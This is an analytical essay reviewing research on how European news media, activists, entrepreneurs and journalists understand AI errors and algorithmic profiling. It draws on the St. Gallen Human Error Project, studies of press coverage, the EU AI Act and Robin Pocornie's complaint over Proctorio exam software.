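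Researchers disagree about whether the press hypes AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". But Vicsek and colleagues found that coverage was cautious in 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles ran from July 2021 to June 2022, overlapping with the last eight months of the St. Gallen study. Three trained coders recorded 40 features of each article, and tests on a subset showed that they mostly agreed. The coverage dealt more with everyday uses and present effects than with speculative futures, and it was more positive when only developers or vendors were discussing their own products.

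These articles come from American newspapers and cover AI in general, not just its errors. Articles about errors ought to be warier, so the contrast with the St. Gallen finding is a little surprising. The two teams' different definitions explain some of it. Vicsek and colleagues count only grand, positive expectations as hype, so a frightened article about machines overtaking people would not qualify, though the St. Gallen team would call it sensationalist.

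João Magalhães and Rik Smit come closer to the St. Gallen view. They studied the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had assumed, but all three newspapers presented AI as inevitable and compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. So a newspaper can avoid hype and still leave out much of what the St. Gallen team found lacking in its sample.

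Fearful news coverage of AI may also have little to do with AI itself. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to judge each article's tone and moral. About 33 per cent of the North American articles on AI were negative, against 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at about 41 per cent. North America also had a larger share of cautionary AI stories, but the gap fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone.

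The St. Gallen sample has no coverage of other technologies for comparison, so it can't show whether German, French and British newspapers treat AI with more awe and fear than they treat vaccines or nuclear power, or whether they cover new technology in general this way.

### AI failures in the news since ChatGPT

The latest articles in the St. Gallen study date from nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the study covers a relatively quiet time for AI news. In the three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues examined, the number of AI articles peaked in 2019 and was lower in 2021 and 2022, before rising sharply in 2023.

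The comparison between humans and machines continued after the change. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) studied 240 British articles on generative AI from 2023 and 248 older and newer ones on big data. Journalists presented both technologies as revolutionary, but they described only generative AI as human-like, while they called big data "vast". Profiling depends on large collections of data under either name, so the label "AI" may itself prompt the comparison with people that the St. Gallen team objects to.

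Allaham and colleagues provide a count of the harms reported in the news, which the St. Gallen findings lack, but for a later period and with only one country in common. They collected online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 in six countries, including the UK, and used a language model to identify and classify the harms. They could not retrieve most of the articles they had found because of paywalls and dead links, so the sample leans towards free news.

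In the British articles, misuse by malicious actors (38.0 per cent) and social, economic and environmental harms (36.8 per cent) came up much more often than discrimination and toxic content (21.2 per cent). An article could count in more than one category.

The American part of the study shows why such counts also need close reading. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 24.9 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Their examples included chatbots that were supposedly skewed against conservatives and a Google system that pictured the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. These stories all fall into one category, although the two groups of journalists had very different ideas of who suffers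 from biased AI.

Even a news story that names the company at fault may not lead to a formal response. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures, drawn mainly from news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined its 962 incidents and found only 48 tagged with a response, such as a public acknowledgement from the company that built or used the system. The figure is low partly because the database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023. Still, many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few formal responses or none. Deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the strongest demands for new laws. There is tentative evidence that organisations tended to get stronger responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

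Many errors never become news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm enters a public database only if somebody detects it, recognises AI as the cause and reports it. Sudden, dramatic and novel failures with vocal, well-resourced victims are the most likely to be recorded. Cases of algorithmic bias that people take to court have a moderate chance.

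Structural injustice was scarce in the St. Gallen articles partly because journalists like drama, and partly because it is hard to detect. When a driverless car kills somebody, there is a wreck, and a regulator investigates. But a woman whom a bank's software wrongly scores as a bad risk gets a polite refusal and may never learn that software was involved, and journalists can't report her case until somebody finds it.

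## What activists, entrepreneurs and journalists said in interviews

The activists the St. Gallen team interviewed said a key problem is that people often don't know AI is making decisions about their lives. The team reports this in *AI bias*, an article in The Conversation that summarises its second report. Even people who know about a system often can't tell how it works or who is responsible when it treats them unfairly.

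### Literacy, regulation and accountability

*Algorithmic Resistance in Europe and the Question of Collective Agency* (Scharenberg and Barassi, 2022) examines how activists challenge algorithms together, whereas other researchers had studied how individual activists do so. Scharenberg and Barassi interviewed ten people from European civil society and non-governmental organisations that oppose algorithmic decision-making, and analysed the text of ten campaign websites. They identified three strategies, which they call algorithmic literacy, algorithmic regulation and algorithmic accountability.

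Suppose a welfare office uses software to choose which claimants to investigate. A group working on literacy would tell claimants that the software exists and what data it uses. A group working on regulation would lobby for a law to restrict it. A group working on accountability would try to make this office answer for its decisions, perhaps by helping a claimant complain. The strategies depend on one another, because claimants must know about the software before they can challenge it, and they will get further if the law entitles them to an explanation.

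Ten interviews can show that these strategies exist, but not which is most common or works best. The websites are also limited because campaigners write them to win support and have little reason to dwell on failures.

### What activists call the problem, and what they want done

The 2024 report has two parts. In the first, Scharenberg and colleagues describe the main European organisations in the field, their missions and their methods. The second, based on interviews, covers how activists understand AI errors and what they think can be done about them. The team's summaries don't give the number of interviews.

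Most interviewees thought that AI can often be racist, discriminatory and reductionist about people. Many added that its errors are symptoms of social problems much older than the technology. The team's example is predictive policing, in which software uses past police data to forecast crime. If officers have searched people more often in one district than in others, the records will show more offences there, and the software will send officers back, where they will find more.

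The team concludes that the underlying inequality needs fixing, "not a technological bug in the system." This goes further than the interviews justify. Ending racial profiling would take years longer than dropping a forecasting program, which a police force could do next month, and people in the district would benefit even if the profiling never ended.

Many interviewees also chose their words carefully. Some hesitated to use the phrase "AI ethics", and some did not mention AI at all, preferring "advanced statistics" or "automated decision making" (ADM). The team connects this with media hype, which forces activists to explain the issue clearly and also dispute the idea that AI can cure social problems. "Advanced statistics" sounds like something an official chose to use and could stop using. But readers who have heard a lot about AI may not realise that an article on "ADM systems" is about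 the same thing.

The activists disagreed more about remedies. Some organisations would accept nothing less than an outright ban on face recognition in public spaces. Others were sceptical of legislation in general and believed regulation alone could not solve every problem. These positions are partly compatible, since a group can campaign for a ban while expecting police to find ways around it.

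Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public spaces, with some exceptions. Police may still use it to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. The ban gave campaigners part of what they wanted, but it doesn't cover searching a database with a still from an old recording, as police did in the Williams case. Weaker rules apply to those searches.

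Scharenberg and colleagues say their report includes successful examples of resistance. In The Conversation they describe one, the lobbying over the AI Act, in which several organisations pointed out problems and in some cases helped close loopholes that technology companies could have exploited.

Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) shows that such a success can be incomplete. Amnesty and its allies persuaded EU institutions to require fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how a system could affect people's rights. But Amnesty doubted that the assessments in the final text would prevent violations. It also complained that the Act would keep important information, including the training data, from the public, which left campaigners without some of the information they needed for accountability.

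### Civil society groups with other priorities

Many organisations that fight discrimination have spent little time on algorithms. For *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) interviewed 30 people from 28 organisations in the European Union between August 2017 and March 2018. They sought variety, speaking to digital and consumer rights groups, antipoverty groups, general human rights organisations and groups representing particular minorities. Their four pilot interviewees did not understand or identify with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination", so the researchers rewrote their questions to ask about technology and data more generally.

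Most of the examples interviewees gave involved simple technology. Local police in Sweden had built a register of Roma that grew to cover the whole country. A Polish city had tried to create a database of homeless people that police and courts could consult. In Britain, the health service agreed to share data with the Home Office, and many migrants avoided medical care as a result. One interviewee described a migrant mother in Poland who couldn't enrol her child in kindergarten online because the form required a national identity number that the child didn't have. The family lost access to a service even though no algorithm had drawn a false conclusion about the child, so the case fits poorly under the St. Gallen team's heading of inaccuracy.

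Some of these groups wanted governments to collect more data. Organisations representing Muslims and people of African descent, for example, pushed for "equality data", statistics on minorities that can expose unequal treatment. Digital rights groups were more likely to worry about data collection itself. They also tended to speak of surveillance as an equal threat to everyone, and one of their representatives said, "we don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism".

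The digital rights organisations in the St. Gallen report sound quite different, since most of the people interviewed there raised racism and discrimination. Digital rights groups may have changed their views after 2018. *Between Antidiscrimination and Data*, Gangadharan and Niklas's earlier report on their interviews (2018), had recommended giving these groups resources to make that change. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook data in elections, broke only as those interviews were ending, and it made the subject far more familiar. The contrast could also come from selection, because the St. Gallen team looked for organisations already fighting algorithmic injustice. Finding out which explanation is right would require interviewing the same organisations again.

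In *Civil society and the (im)possibilities of algorithmic contestation in migration governance*, Eneva and Gámez (2025) used interviews, documents and online observation to study organisations in Sweden and Norway. They found growing awareness of the harm that algorithms can do to migrants, but limited ability to organise meaningful opposition. They argue that to contest a system, groups need access to information, a shared vocabulary and recognition that they have a right to intervene. These are hard to obtain in countries where people trust the state and governments want to restrict migration.

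This qualifies the St. Gallen team's finding that resistance is possible. Success with lawmakers in Brussels may not help a small refugee organisation that wants to know how a national migration agency sorts its files. The activists' preference for "ADM" over "AI" also seems less trivial if people need a shared vocabulary to act together.

A newer study, Systemic Justice's *Revisiting systemic (in)justices* (2025), draws on conversations with 40 representatives of community groups across Europe about the harms they experience and how they challenge them. It treats governments' use of AI against marginalised people as part of a wider injustice, much as the St. Gallen interviewees do.

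### Entrepreneurs and the limits of profiling

*What AI Can't Know*, the project's article on European tech entrepreneurs, connects the failure of algorithmic profiling to produce knowledge about people with the entrepreneurs' "cultural conflicts" over AI ethics. Its full title includes the phrase "AI ethics", which some activists hesitate to use. Poux-Berthe, Patra, Barassi and Di Salvo wrote the article for the special issue of the Annals of the Fondazione Luigi Einaudi on AI's failed epistemologies. Di Salvo circulated the issue's call for papers in March 2024, so the article is later than that.

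The connection is plausible, because people who disagree about what software can detect will probably disagree about what a responsible company should sell. For example, two founders might consider a program that rates job applicants' honesty from video interviews. One believes that honesty shows in a person's face and voice, and that the program only needs better data. For this founder, ethics means testing whether the program works equally well for everyone. The other believes that no amount of video can reveal honesty, so the ethical decision is not to build the program. An ethics code that requires fairness tests would satisfy the first founder but would not address the second founder's objection.

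Entrepreneurs who criticize AI also have something to sell, and a company that offers privacy tools or audits will gain customers if people distrust mainstream AI. Their criticism may still be right, but this is a reason to compare what they say in interviews with what their companies do.

### Journalists on the critical AI beat

After studying activists and entrepreneurs, the team turned to journalists. Di Salvo said in 2023 that researchers in journalism studies were mostly asking how AI would change newsrooms. The team instead wanted to know how reporters see their own part in the public struggle over what AI is and should do. It interviewed European journalists on what Di Salvo calls the "critical AI beat", who investigate failing AI systems and challenge unrealistic claims about the technology.

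Di Salvo says this beat is still niche, even within technology journalism. These reporters are therefore probably not typical of the journalists whose articles the team found sensationalist.

The team presented preliminary results at the Future of Journalism conference in Cardiff in September 2023. The journalists considered AI errors "extremely real and significant", and thought they might be early signs of social struggles that reporters will have to cover. This is unsurprising, since reporters who thought the errors trivial would probably cover something else. It would be more informative to learn how these journalists decide that an error is worth a story, or how they get evidence when a company refuses to provide it.

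The team does not seem to have published fuller results. The project's *Research Diary* has an April 2024 podcast episode about the AI beat with the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, but no posts between then and July 2025 on the interview findings.

### Three proposals at the 2024 conference

The team brought an entrepreneur, a journalist and an activist to its public conference, "Machines That Fail Us", in St. Gallen on 24 June 2024. Stefania Milan, professor of critical data studies at the University of Amsterdam, gave the keynote. She objected to technology designed for a standardised person, such as Germany's pandemic contact-tracing app. Its first versions worked only on the latest smartphones, which excluded the many people with older models. Milan called for strong regulation, ethical guidelines and more public awareness of the technology's weaknesses.

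According to the Human Error Project's account of the event, the three panellists proposed different remedies:

- Lorna Goulden, an entrepreneur, wanted more technology, such as tools that give people control over their data or help developers to build in transparency and privacy.
- Luca Zorloni, a journalist at Wired, wanted a legal duty to publish algorithms that have a major influence on the public sphere.
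- Ilia Siatitsa of Privacy International, a campaign group, wanted developers to design for the most vulnerable people first and only then extend a product to everyone else.

Each proposal suits some errors better than others. Publishing code would help researchers who want to know why a social network promotes certain posts, but they would learn little from a face recognition program's code about how often it fails on dark skin. To find that out, somebody has to test the program on people. Siatitsa's approach would require such tests before release, though a developer would need to know in advance which users are most vulnerable. Goulden's data controls would help a person whose shopping history ends up in a credit score, but not a student who has to use the university's exam software.

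The panellists agreed that resistance to harmful AI is too fragmented, and Goulden urged organisations to unite against the big technology companies. Gangadharan and Niklas's interviews suggest that better coordination will not be enough, because the groups disagree about whether to collect more data on minorities and whether they should work on racism.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Conference participants discussed the case of Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam. During the pandemic the university held exams online and used Proctorio, a program that watches students through their webcams to detect cheating. Pocornie's screen showed "No Face found", and she had to shine a lamp in her face throughout the exam so the program could detect it. The program also logged her out several times, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online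 proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*.

Pocornie suspected that her skin colour was the cause and complained to the university. In an account for BASF, the chemical company, she recalls that it took months to find the right office. The university replied that other students also had trouble logging in, for reasons unrelated to skin colour. With help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, Pocornie then took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The institute can rule on discrimination, but its decisions are not binding and it can't impose fines or award damages.

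In December 2022 the institute issued an interim ruling in her favour. It relied on research showing that face recognition generally works less well on darker skin, and found discrimination plausible enough to shift the burden of proof to the university, which had ten weeks to refute the suspicion. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reported that the university had not provided other students' average login times and that an external investigation for Proctorio was not public.

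On 17 October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie by using the software. Ad Valvas's *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the university had shown other causes for her login problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software for discrimination beforehand, because the university had acted under the pressure of the pandemic and relied on information from Proctorio.

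Pocornie's supporters disputed the university's evidence. One of its own professors had written the statistical report, and Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights tech November 2023* (2023) argued that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination. The institute left open whether such software could discriminate in other situations.

Pocornie did win on another point. The university had taken seven months to deal with her complaint, and the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In its statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised and acknowledged that it had not handled the complaint "with sufficient care", but it did not mention that the institute had called this discrimination.

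The Human Error Project's account of the conference was published eight months after the final ruling but doesn't mention it. The account presents the case as a vivid illustration of how AI can be racist, and states as fact that the software failed because it had dealt mainly with white people. Pocornie reasonably suspected this, but the institute had rejected that explanation in her case. As in the Williams case, error rates for a whole group could not show what caused one person's problem.

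The case is a much better example of un-accountability. A student needed a campaign group, a human rights institute and more than two years of argument to get an explanation for a message on a screen, and even then experts disagreed about it. The only discrimination the institute found was in how people at the university treated the complaint, and better software would not have prevented that.

### Whom the team did not interview

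The staff who bought Proctorio's software could explain why they trusted the company's information, and what would have persuaded the university to test the program first. The activists, entrepreneurs and journalists in the Human Error Project are not well placed to do so, and the project's interview plan left out the agencies that use profiling, as well as large developers.

The interviews are good evidence of why critics object to profiling and how they talk about it, but weak evidence of why institutions keep using it. A benefits official might know that a program makes mistakes and still prefer it to a six-month backlog. Activists who assume that officials believe vendors' claims would then spend their effort exposing errors the officials already accept.

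The interviews also can't show how widespread any view is. The team's choice of interviewees partly explains why most activists in the sample thought AI could be racist, and completing all 100 planned interviews would not change that if the rest came from the same circles. Gangadharan and Niklas learned something unexpected because they included organisations with no particular interest in algorithms. One interviewee from a group working on behalf of a minority called algorithmic discrimination "very sublime, sophisticated" and said the group already had a lot of work to do.
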